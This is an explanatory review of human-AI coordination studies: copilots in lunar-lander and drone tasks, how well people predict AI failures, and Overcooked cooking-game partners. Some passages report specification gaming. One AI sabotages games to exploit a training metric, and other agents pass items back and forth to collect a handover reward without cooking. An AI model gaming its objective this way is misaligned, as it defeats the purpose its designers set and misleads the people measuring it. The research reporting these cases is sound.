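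In each task, 16 people flew with this copilot and with a placebo that changed nothing, without being told which was which. The real copilot raised success and cut crashes in both tasks, although it had never trained on Lunar Reacher. In the landing task, players succeeded in 90% of rounds on average. Players also rated the real copilot as more consistent than the placebo, even though the placebo behaved the same way every time. They may have been rating how steadily the craft flew.

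Schaff and Walter trained this copilot with human proxies that imitated nine beginners. The proxies crashed in 99.6% of rounds on their own and in only 1.5% with the copilot, but even with it they landed successfully in just 0.3%. These results suggested that the copilot would keep real people from crashing but almost never help them land. That forecast was badly wrong, although the proxies were useful for training. Laggy and noisy simulated pilots erred in the opposite direction. They did well with copilots that could not keep the imitators from crashing, and Schaff and Walter concluded that such simple models don't capture how people fly.

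The gains were smaller in a harder task, flying a simulated drone that moves and tilts in every direction. Of 16 people, 11 crashed significantly less with the copilot, but only seven succeeded significantly more often. The copilot often overrode the pilot's commands in order to steady the drone, and more rounds ran out of time.

Du and colleagues built a preference for stability into the copilot's reward by using empowerment, a measure of how many distinguishable future states someone can reach from the present one. A craft tumbling toward the ground can reach far fewer states than a steady one. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long during play, so they estimated it by simulating ten random continuations from each state and measuring how widely the final positions varied.

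Twenty people played the simulated lander with two copilots, one with this bonus and one without. Average success was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it. These results don't include a condition without a copilot, so they can't show how much either copilot improved on flying alone. Players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control with it on average, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover without ever landing.

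### When should a copilot step in?

McMahan and colleagues started from a copilot that is always active. The copilot is a diffusion model, a type of AI that learns to remove random noise from data, and this one learned from an expert's flights. It adds some noise to the pilot's command and then removes noise, which pulls the command toward something the expert might have done.

The system replaces the pilot's command with the copilot's alternative only if the alternative has a higher estimated value for every possible landing site. The pilot can therefore steer left, which may be right for a site on the left, but the copilot takes over for any step in which the pilot's command would flip the craft, since that is wrong wherever the site is.

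Eight people flew the simulated lander with two joysticks in all three conditions, without knowing which one they were in:

| Condition | Success | Crash | Out of time | Landed in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Constant copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Selective copilot | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Players also rated the selective copilot as easier to fly with than the constant one, and felt that their inputs affected the craft more.

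It still crashed more than twice as often as the constant copilot, so which is better depends on how much worse a crash is than a late or misplaced landing. If a crash is more than about six times as bad, the constant copilot does less damage overall. Counting only successful landings hides this tradeoff, which would matter a great deal in an aircraft.

Constant help can also ruin good control. In a simulated task with a two-jointed robot arm, an expert AI pilot hit 18.8 targets per minute alone, none with constant help from the copilot, and 18.8 with selective help. No people took part in that test. The selective rule also needs value estimates from an expert, which McMahan and colleagues trained in simulation, but no such expert is available for many real machines.

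### Landing a drone from 11 metres away

The best physical evidence comes from Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*. The 28 participants landed a real drone on one of nine small platforms. They stood about 11 metres from the middle platform, where the drone's distance is hard to judge, and floodlights kept them from using its shadow as a guide. Each participant made ten landings alone and ten with an AI assistant, which used the drone's cameras but didn't receive the target platform's number. The drone flew at the average of the person's and the assistant's velocity commands.

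With AI assistance, the average success rate rose from 51.4% to 98.2%. Even the worst assisted person succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the best unassisted person. Landings also took about a third less time.

Backman and colleagues trained the assistant entirely in simulation, with simulated users who differed in skill, speed, abruptness with the joystick and willingness to follow the assistant. These users start with a wrong estimate of where the platform is and correct it as they fly, which resembles human difficulty more closely than random key presses do. When one of them flew the real drone with the assistant, it succeeded in 98% of 50 landings, almost exactly the human rate. An earlier version of the simulated users, which didn't model speed and abruptness, produced a worse assistant, with 81.6% success in simulated tests compared with 96.4%. This suggests that simulated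 users can predict human results well when they make the mistakes that matter in the task.

They also adapted the method of Reddy and colleagues to the drone. In simulation, the adapted method missed the centre of the target by an average of 0.33 metres, compared with 0.08 metres for their own assistant, and it learned successfully only when they trained it in the same arena where they tested it. The comparison included no human pilots, and the researchers were testing a rival to their own system, but the result suggests that success in one lander game is weak evidence of success with other vehicles.

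In the study, the drone flew only indoors, within a motion-capture system, and the researchers handled take-off. Nearly half the participants had never flown a drone, so the jump in success mostly applies to people with little experience.

### Faster copilots and the pilot's own skill

*FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a copilot that makes decisions faster than an ordinary diffusion copilot. A lander that runs at 50 steps per second leaves 20 milliseconds for each decision, and the ordinary copilot used between 10 and 19 milliseconds in the paper's tests. The new one needs about one or two because it removes the noise in a single step. It raised a laggy pilot's success rate from 40% to 88%, compared with 76% for the ordinary copilot. When the pilot's only fault was pushing the controls too weakly, the ordinary copilot did better, at 93% against 80%. The lander pilots were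 all simulated, but ten people tested the system on a physical robot arm that inserts pegs into holes.

By 2026, some researchers were sharing control with general-purpose robot models instead of copilots trained for one game. In *SAPS* (2026), people could steer a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Fourteen people used it in simulation and 13 on a physical robot. People and the model together succeeded more often than the model alone in both settings, and on the physical robot they also succeeded more often than people steering without the model. People spent less than half the time intervening. The lander studies' basic finding also appears with this much newer kind of AI: a person and an AI can do better together than either alone.

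These success rates don't measure how a copilot affects the pilot's own skill. Backman and colleagues found no sign that people flew differently alone after ten assisted landings, but ten landings are too few to build or lose much skill. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect directly in *Proximal State Nudging*. Pilots may credit themselves with a good landing that the copilot produced, and so never learn to correct their mistakes.

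Their copilot estimates how much better a learner would do from each situation with help than without it. A small difference means the situation is too easy or too hard to teach much. The copilot guides the learner toward situations where the difference is large, and reduces its help there. In Lunar Lander, simulated learners trained this way landed better on their own than learners trained with the copilot of Reddy and colleagues. In a study of sixty people practising racing or parallel parking in a driving simulator, unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much with this copilot as with ordinary blended control, with half as many collisions as in practice without help. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit for people learning to fly a lander.

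### Can people tell when an AI pilot will fail?

Someone who supervises an AI has to notice trouble early enough to act. Kandul and colleagues used the lander to test whether people predict an AI's failures as accurately as a human's. After the practice rounds, their 119 students watched recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the landing, and the student guessed whether the landing would succeed. Correct guesses could earn money, but the students got no feedback between landings. At the end, they estimated how many of their guesses had been right.

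The human usually steadied the craft above the site and came down between the flags, while the AI tended to land outside the flags and then slide along the ground into place, a strategy it had found on its own. Kandul and colleagues chose recordings in which both succeeded equally often, so that neither would be easier to predict just because it was better at landing. The experiment also compared a group that knew who was flying with one that didn't.

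| Correct guesses | AI flying | Human flying |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, pilot unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, pilot unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Overall, students predicted correctly about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the human. Knowing who was flying made no difference, so the gap probably comes from the AI's unfamiliar way of landing and not from prejudice about AI. The students believed they had done equally well with both. Those who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

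The 59% score is slightly lower than a student would have gotten by always answering "success", since 60% of the landings succeeded. But the guesses were somewhat informative. Students who knew that an AI was flying predicted success for 62% of its good landings and 46% of its bad ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. For the human pilot, the difference was 36 points.

The experiment used only one AI, which had an odd strategy, and the students had just spent 30 rounds trying to land in the human way. An AI that came straight down might have been as easy to predict as a person. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can be harder to predict than a person who performs equally well, but not that AIs generally are. The students also never saw how the AI's decisions turned out, as people who work with a system for months do.

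### From predicting an AI to controlling it

Kandul and colleagues conclude that an AI may be harder to control than another person wherever control depends on prediction. But the students in their study never controlled anything, so the step from prediction to control needs a separate argument.

By a rough calculation from their figures, a student who took over whenever they expected the AI to fail would take over about 45% of landings, including 38% of those the AI would have completed. If the student then landed successfully 10.5% of the time, as in practice, overall success would drop from 60% to about 42%. With the human pilot, it would drop to about 47%. Even a student who foresaw every failure would raise success only from 60% to 64%, so the main obstacle to useful control for these students was their poor flying.

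Prediction matters more for a skilled supervisor. Someone who could predict outcomes as well as the students did would have to save at least 52% of the landings they took over from the AI to do more good than harm, but only 41% of those they took over from the human. The calculation assumes that taking over halfway is as hard as flying the whole round, and that doomed landings are no harder to save than others. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but the calculation still supports a limited version of the paper's conclusion, in which a supervisor needs more skill if the AI is unpredictable.

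The argument applies less well to a pilot who shares control throughout, because that pilot can see the craft drift and steer against it a moment later, without having to forecast the outcome from the first half of the landing. The pilot does have to anticipate how the copilot will respond to the next command, which Kandul and colleagues didn't measure.

### Flying with something else to do

All these pilots could give the game their full attention, but one reason to have a copilot at work is that the person has other things to do. Momose, Weekes and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of Effective Human-Agent Teams*, had players fly a lander with an AI while doing a memory task. Players had to work out when the AI needed their help, and the study measured performance by combined accuracy on both tasks.

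The researchers expected strong and weak teams to show different patterns of control inputs, and expected the difference to be clearer when a display gave the player a better picture of the situation. The patterns did differ, but the preliminary results were inconclusive. Even a conclusive difference would not have shown why strong teams scored higher. Well-timed help may raise scores, or a good memory may both raise a player's score and leave more attention for timing. To separate these explanations, researchers could instruct randomly chosen players to step in at particular moments.

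### One vehicle, no conversation

Lunar-lander games let researchers vary factors that are hard to separate in real work. Researchers can adjust the pilot's authority with a single number, change when the AI copilot steps in without changing how well it flies, and compare a predictable copilot with an unpredictable one that lands equally often. The game's record shows every disagreement as a difference between the pilot's command and the one the engines received.

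The pilot and copilot can't talk to each other. The copilot has to infer the pilot's goal from key presses, and the pilot has to infer the copilot's from how the craft moves. Of the 28 people who landed the real drone for Backman and colleagues, eight liked the subtlety of the help most, but six disliked not knowing what the assistant was trying to do, and one called it "completely invisible". Six suggested adding sounds or visual signals, for example to show when the assistant was acting. A brief signal might have solved this problem, but a better flying algorithm would not have.

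The partners also have little chance to divide the work. Some participants in that study wanted to keep the throttle and leave only the horizontal position to the assistant, but the system averaged all their commands with the assistant's. The four people who flew the drone for Reddy and colleagues came closer to dividing the work when they aimed the camera and then let go of the controls, but the researchers had already determined who would do what by choosing which information the copilot received. A lander pilot never has to work out whether the copilot is already doing a job, or which of two jobs to do first.

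## What have cooking games shown about coordinating with an AI?

The two chefs in a cooking game have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way, unlike a lander pilot and copilot. Researchers have used these games mainly to study why an AI that plays very well with a copy of itself often plays badly with a person, and how to train a better partner.

### The research version of Overcooked

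Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the commercial game, and most later studies have used or adapted their version. The kitchen is a grid of squares. At every time step, each chef takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Onions and dishes never run out, so the score is limited only by time.

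The five standard kitchens make different demands:

| Kitchen | Arrangement | What the players have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | Avoid bumping into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each chef is closer to some things than the other chef is | Give each job to the chef who is better placed for it |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Travel between opposite corners without blocking each other |
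| Forced Coordination | Each chef can reach only part of the kitchen | Pass items across, because neither can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a long counter | Discover that passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them around |

The Forced Coordination kitchen is an example of required cooperation, because neither partner can finish the task alone. In the other kitchens, a good player can deliver soups without help.

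### Why self-play fails with people

Self-play, which trains an AI only with copies of itself, has produced AIs that beat the best human players at games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues used two tiny games to explain why that success doesn't carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, the AI chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the AI chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but the human partner makes a mistake and both get 1 point, the worst possible result.

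Self-play can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, such as which side to take when two people meet in a corridor. AIs that train together settle on conventions that no person helped choose. In the card game Hanabi, AIs learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

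### A worked example with two directions

Suppose two chefs have to circle a narrow kitchen. If both go clockwise, or both go counterclockwise, they deliver ten soups and score 200. If they go in opposite directions, they keep blocking each other, deliver two soups and score 40. (These numbers are invented.)

A self-play AI always meets a partner going its own way, so it scores 200 in training whichever direction it settles on. Now pair AIs that were trained separately, which researchers call cross-play. If each AI was equally likely to settle on either direction, half the pairs match, and the average score is

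½ × 200 + ½ × 40 = 120

More generally, if a fraction *p* of the AIs go clockwise, two of them go the same way with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Even if nine in ten go clockwise, the average is only about 171.

Real kitchens involve more than one such choice. Suppose the players also have to agree on which pot to fill first and who fetches the dishes, and any mismatch reduces the score to 40. Only one pair in eight then agrees on all three choices, and the average score falls to 60. Every AI still scores 200 with its own copy.

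A more flexible AI could wait briefly to see which way its partner goes and then follow, scoring perhaps 190 with either kind of partner. Always going clockwise scores 200 in self-play, so training removes this flexibility. But if half the training partners go each way, always going clockwise averages only 120, and the AI does better by watching first. Most of the training methods that followed are meant to create this incentive.

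Zhang and colleagues found that in one corner of Coordination Ring, some of their separately trained AIs set off clockwise with an onion and others counterclockwise. Carroll and colleagues also saw self-play AIs keep to one direction in that layout, repeatedly colliding with people until the person gave way. A person who learns to give way recovers some of the lost points, so a self-play AI may do better with people than with an equally inflexible AI.

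### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing together on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. After discarding very poor games, they had 12 to 17 recordings for each kitchen, which they divided into two sets. From each set they built an imitation player by behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict what a person would do next. The network received 64 facts about the situation, such as the distance to the nearest onion. The imitation players sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

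Carroll and colleagues trained a new AI with one imitation player and tested it with the other, which served as a human proxy. They compared this AI with one trained by self-play and one trained in a group whose members played each other, with altered copies of the best replacing the worst. The two comparison AIs scored very well with themselves but much worse with the proxy, and they struggled to do even as well as the imitation player did. The AI trained with the imitation player did much better.

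A planning program that computed near-optimal moves for both chefs also did badly with the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to occur because the program assumed its partner would move with perfect efficiency, but people are much slower.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the three trained AIs. The AI trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either of the other two. It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases, people paired with this AI also scored significantly higher than pairs of people. Everyone played the kitchens in the same order, so practice could explain some of the differences between kitchens, but the fixed order doesn't bias the comparison of AIs.

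The advantage was smaller with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn to work around a rigid partner, which their proxy couldn't do. In Cramped Room, for instance, the self-play AI always took the same route to the serving area, even when a person was in the way, and people learned to stand somewhere else.

The experiment doesn't show why the human model helped. The model behaves more randomly than a self-play AI, so it may have helped just by exposing its partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because the group-trained AI and the planner had failed too, but later research found that unfamiliar situations explain much of the failure. Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one AI in many kitchens, which other researchers later did.

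### Training with a varied population

Recording people is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to do without it. Their method, fictitious co-play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 AIs separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save each AI before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. This gives 96 partners.
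3. Stop those partners from learning, and train a new AI to score as well as possible with partners drawn from the pool.

Partners trained from different starting points follow different conventions, such as moving clockwise or counterclockwise, and earlier versions of them are less skilled. The partners can no longer learn, so the new AI has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested how much the earlier versions mattered by training another AI with only the 32 finished partners. The table gives the average number of deliveries per game across five kitchens:

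| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play AIs | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained AIs | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Partners with different network designs improved the second AI but not the first. Imperfect partners were therefore a large part of why the method worked, which fits the explanation that self-play AIs fail partly because they never train with partners who play badly.

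In the human study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games, with the AIs and kitchens in random order. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play AI delivered the most soups on average, and participants preferred it to every other AI. It also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, whereas the other AIs strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners got "stuck" until the participant moved aside.

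Strouse and colleagues' AI, which trained with a varied population of partners, outperformed other AIs, including one trained with a human model, as in the study by Carroll and colleagues. But Strouse and colleagues built that model from only five recorded games per kitchen, so their result shows that a varied population can do better than a small amount of human data. More human data might have changed the result, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

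They also warn that more complicated games might need an unrealistically large population of AIs. For example, ten independent two-way choices give 1,024 possible combinations, too many for 32 AIs to represent.

### Preferences and conventions the score leaves out

Training partners that learn only to score highly also won't do some things that people do for other reasons. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions in a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves. The score-seeking partners all cook onion soup, so an AI trained with them spoils the person's tomato soup. The proposed remedy, hidden-utility self-play, trains the AI with partners that have preferences besides the score, without telling the AI what those preferences are.

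Sarkar and colleagues trained each new convention to score well with itself and badly in cross-play with the conventions they had already found. They used cross-play to tell whether two conventions differ because comparing movements can exaggerate the difference. Two teams may walk different routes but divide the work in the same way, so their members could swap partners without scoring worse.

That let an AI cheat. It could put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, see whether its partner picked it up, and sabotage the game if the partner didn't. The AI would then look incompatible with other conventions even if it normally cooked the same way. Sarkar and colleagues countered this by starting some training games with a random mixture of partners' moves and then rewarding cooperation for the rest of the game. The AI could then no longer tell from an odd opening whether sabotage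 would be rewarded.

In a test with 25 people, the resulting AI scored 3.68 on average in Coordination Ring, compared with 2.08 for the self-play AI and 3.25 for an expert human partner. The AI's slight lead over the expert was only just statistically significant.

They also estimated which of eight conventions people were following at different moments. Of the 25 people, 20 most often followed the convention that self-play had found, but nobody followed any convention perfectly. Most people's habits were therefore fairly close to those of the self-play AI that did so badly with them. This suggests that a good partner also has to cope when someone departs from a familiar convention.

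Another way to add variety is to generate partners automatically. The method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), called GAMMA, learns from recorded games played by simulated players, people or both. It then produces new simulated partners, including some whose behaviour falls between that of the recorded players. Newer AIs are often compared with it. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines generated partners with adversarial training, which searches for partners that are difficult for the AI to work with. Its study of 40 people used the two most complex kitchens, including one with two possible dishes, because simple kitchens offer fewer ways to misunderstand a partner.

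### Partners that adapt during play

An AI can also try to identify its partner's strategy during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* sorts recorded play into a few types of strategy and trains an AI to respond to each type. During a game, the AI predicts what a partner of each type would do next and gives more weight to the types whose predicted moves match the partner's actual moves.

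Because people may change strategy, the method also takes a little weight from every type at each step and redistributes it equally among them. For example, suppose there are two types, clockwise and counterclockwise, and each gives its own direction a probability of 0.8. After ten clockwise moves, ordinary updating favours the clockwise type by about a million to one. If the partner then turns around, the AI needs 11 counterclockwise moves to favour the counterclockwise type. If it redistributes a tenth of the weight at each step, it needs only two.

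In the human study, 119 people each played with three AIs, in kitchens with two recipes and a time limit on orders. The adaptive AI scored higher than both GAMMA and an AI trained directly with a population. People also rated it higher for fluency and trust than the population-trained AI. People took only three or four actions per second in a game that allows ten, so the researchers slowed all the AIs down. Otherwise, an AI might have raised the score through speed alone.

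In Forced Coordination, the adaptive AI did worse than the simpler one with simulated partners, scoring 57 against 79 when both had learned from the most varied population. The researchers suggest that weak training partners kept the adaptive AI from delivering many soups, so it had few successes to learn from.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, used a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Their AI reads its last five games with a partner and uses them to choose its next action, without any further training. The developers of language models call this in-context learning. In Coordination Ring, 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four AIs:

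| AI partner | Average score | Rating for adaptivity | Chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Trained with a varied population | 53.0 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation of well-matched partners | 51.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 40.5 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner, but they rated it only slightly more adaptive than the population-trained AI, so its higher score may not be due to adaptation alone. The study also shows that testing with simulated partners can be misleading. With AI partners in the same kitchen, hidden-utility self-play scored 41.1 and CooT 38.3, which gave no indication that CooT would do so much better with people.

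In a separate simulation, Wang and colleagues switched CooT's partner without warning, and CooT needed one to six games to recover. That is faster than retraining an AI, but a person who plays only one game with CooT wouldn't benefit.

Most of these methods use simulated partners that don't adapt, but real people do. In the study by McDonald and Gonzalez, for example, players gradually took over more of the deliveries. To address this, Biswas and colleagues trained an AI with adaptive partners. During training, the AI learned to make the first move or test its partner, while the partner learned to wait and follow.

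### New partners in new kitchens

Nearly all of these AIs trained in the same kitchens where they were later tested with people. Zhang and colleagues describe how Jha and colleagues (2025) instead used self-play across many automatically generated kitchens, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. This AI coordinated well with people although it had trained only with itself. Conventions that depend on the position of one pot are little use in such training, because the pot's position changes between kitchens.

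Zhang and colleagues found that training in new kitchens alone was not enough. In a simple game in which two players must meet at the same goal, an AI trained only with varied goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an AI that had also trained with varied partners.

They then trained a cooking AI with a population of partners across many kitchens and had it learn to predict the next state of the game, which requires predicting what its partner will do. In the study with 73 people, this AI scored highest in both test kitchens, although it had never trained in either and most of the other AIs had. People rated it more adaptive and less frustrating than the others.

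The AI's internal activity contained information about its partner's skill, and its behaviour changed with that skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, since that partner would probably help fill it. With a weaker partner, it put the onion in another pot to complete at least one soup. The AI's estimates of people's skill only loosely matched their reported experience, so the results are better evidence that it adapts usefully to its partners than that it judges each person accurately.

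*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* varied an AI's training partners by blocking certain game states, which made the partners play imperfectly. When 40 people played across the five standard kitchens, teams with this AI scored significantly higher than teams with earlier AIs. As in many of these studies, the games lasted only a minute, which left little time to adapt.

### Two people and an AI

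An AI that joins two people has to fit in with how they are already learning to work together. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) tested this with a method that rewards an AI for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. The AI also learns to steer the game toward the patterns of successful past teams. Rewarding teammates directly for handing over items had worked badly, because they could collect the reward by passing items back and forth without cooking.

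Ten people each played with an AI, and another 20 played in pairs with an AI. Every team played with three AIs in three kitchens: Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and Pipeline, where ingredients pass through a longer chain of steps. Nobody was allowed to talk. The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, so slow players didn't hold their team back.

The table shows the two kitchens where the new AI scored significantly higher than both of its rivals:

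| Team and kitchen | New AI | Trained with a varied population | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person and an AI, Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people and an AI, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The kitchens and participants differed between the two rows, so the larger scores in the second row don't mean that a second person improved the team. The study shows that a training method can help in a team of three, but the benefit appeared in only one of the three kitchens at each team size. With ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits in the other kitchens.

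Simulation accurately predicted only some of the results with people. In the Pipeline kitchen, the new AI's advantage over the population-trained AI was about 16% both in ordinary simulation and with one person. The advantage there was 107% when Sheng and Paleja used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to play partners with different personalities. Simulation also suggested a clear benefit for teams of three in Pipeline, but with people the significant benefit appeared in Forced Coordination.

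People trusted the AI teammates less than their human teammates. The score also leaves out interdependence, which *Who is Helping Whom?* measures separately.

### Psychologists and the commercial game

All of these experiments use simplified kitchens where players don't talk. To study how teammates talk and divide roles, some psychologists have instead used the commercial game *Overcooked! 2*. *CHAOPT* (Bishop, Burgess and colleagues, 2020) presented the game as a testbed. Up to four players prepare several recipes against the clock while fires break out, chefs fall into chasms and kitchens change shape. A division of labour that worked at the start may fail a minute later, and the players then have to discuss a new one.

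Bishop and colleagues argue that this gives the game psychological fidelity, because players have to keep track of each other and renegotiate roles under pressure. They compare its chaos to that of battlefields and emergency rooms.

The researchers couldn't replace the game's software with their own AI, so they used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person played the part of the AI and spoke to the participant through a voice-altering app. They counted each player's useful actions, such as chopping or serving, and calculated each player's share of the work. They also measured how often players offered information without being asked, which earlier research had linked to better team performance.

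The COVID-19 pandemic cut the study short, leaving only nine pilot participants. Seven played beside a human partner, one played with a human in another room, and one played with the supposed AI, so the study couldn't compare human and AI partners. The measures did pick up differences between players and levels. For example, the skilled partners made a larger share of their remarks without being asked than the participants did.

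Some of the measures need careful interpretation. Participants' share of the work rose over the first three levels, but this may not reflect learning, because the third level separated the players on two rafts and the participant's raft usually had most of the cooking equipment. Raw scores fell over the same levels, while scores adjusted for difficulty were highest on the third.

Bishop and colleagues conclude that the game meets the requirements of psychological fidelity. Their description of its demands makes that plausible, but the pilot didn't compare players' thinking or communication with those of a real team. Without that comparison, a measure that responds to a harder kitchen may not capture what happens in an emergency room.

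In *Two Many Cooks*, Rosero, Dinh and colleagues (2021) planned a larger study with about 102 experienced players recruited from online forums. Half would believe their partner was a person and half would believe it was an AI, but a hidden person would play the partner in both cases. Players would give spoken instructions, and the partner would answer only with the game's emoticons. Each player would complete three easy levels and three demanding ones.

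The paper presents a plan, so it has predictions rather than results. Rosero and colleagues expected heavier demands to harm communication and performance, especially when players believed they were working with an AI. The design is useful because any difference between the groups should come from the players' beliefs rather than the partner's ability, but only if the hidden person plays the same way in both roles.

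Rosero and colleagues defined communication quality as the share of a player's commands that the partner accepted. This share is easy to calculate, but it would fall if the partner sensibly ignored an order to fetch more rice while the kitchen was on fire.

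## Does a high score mean good teamwork?

Most cooking-game studies rank AI partners by how many soups the team delivers. This ranking is fair if the goal is to deliver more soup, but researchers often also treat it as evidence that an AI coordinates or cooperates well. Whether the score measures those abilities is a question of construct validity. A team can also score highly because the AI does most of the cooking, the kitchen requires little coordination, or the person has learned to work around the AI's habits.

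### Unfamiliar situations or clashing habits?

AI researchers often measure coordination by the gap between an AI's score when paired with a copy of itself and its score when paired with a separately trained partner (cross-play). Conflicting strategies can cause this gap, as when two chefs circle a kitchen in opposite directions, but it can also appear in games where strategies can't conflict.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can always tell the animal from whether the number is odd or even. The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play. Each pair did well together, but Bobs often failed with another pair's Alice because she pressed buttons they had never seen used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed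 buttons at random guessed perfectly with every partner.

The researchers saw similar failures when they played with published cooking AIs. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, leaving plates on several counters could stop an AI from making progress. The AI stood in a corner or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again.

To find out how much of the gap in the cooking game comes from unfamiliar situations, they changed where training games begin:

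1. Let ten AIs play in every possible pairing, and save every tenth state of those games.
2. Train each AI further by self-play, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. Repeat this ten times during training, collecting new states each time.

An AI might therefore start with plates on counters where it would never have put them. But its training partner is always a copy of itself, so it never practises with anyone who has different habits. The table compares these AIs with ten that had the same amount of ordinary self-play training.

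| Kitchen | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: other AIs | Gap | Saved states: own copy | Saved states: other AIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

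Gessler and colleagues conclude that the old game mostly tests whether an AI can handle unfamiliar states. They add that both players see the whole kitchen, so neither has information the other needs, and that most of the kitchens have few good strategies.

The evidence for this is strong in Forced Coordination, where 87% of the gap disappeared, and weaker in Counter Circuit (58%) and Coordination Ring (40%). The Coordination Ring figure understates the improvement, because the AIs also got better at playing with their own copies. But in both Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, they still lost about a quarter of their score when they played with other AIs. The saved states may have missed some situations, or the AIs may have had incompatible habits. Coordination Ring has two equally good directions of travel, and practice from varied starting points doesn't help two chefs settle on the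 same one.

The test was also easier than playing with a stranger. The saved states came from games among the same ten AIs that later played together, so each AI had practised in situations its test partners created. All ten also practised from the same collection of states, which may have pushed them toward similar habits. This design is reasonable for diagnosing the cause of the gap, but it doesn't show how the AIs would do with newcomers, and the tests included no people.

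Coping with unfamiliar situations is still valuable, since people often do things a self-play AI has never seen. But an AI can improve its cross-play score without working out anything about its partner's intentions.

### What hidden information adds

Gessler and colleagues therefore built a new version of the game in which players have to communicate. Each chef sees only the nearby squares, and there are several possible recipes. In the new test kitchens, only one chef can see which recipe the team has to cook. That chef can signal by moving in a certain way or leaving an ingredient on a counter.

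The test kitchens differ in what else helps the players understand each other. In Grounded Coordination, the informed chef can give up some points to press a button that shows the recipe to the other chef. Test-Time Protocol has no such button, but the players find out whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they play. Demo Cook has neither, so the informed chef has to start cooking and rely on the other to infer the recipe from the ingredients.

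The table shows the AI's average scores in the simpler version of each kitchen, paired first with a copy of itself and then with other AIs trained by the same method. Scores can be negative because the game deducts points for wrong dishes.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from saved states | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 64, 46 |
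| Test-Time Protocol | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 35, 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 22, 1 |

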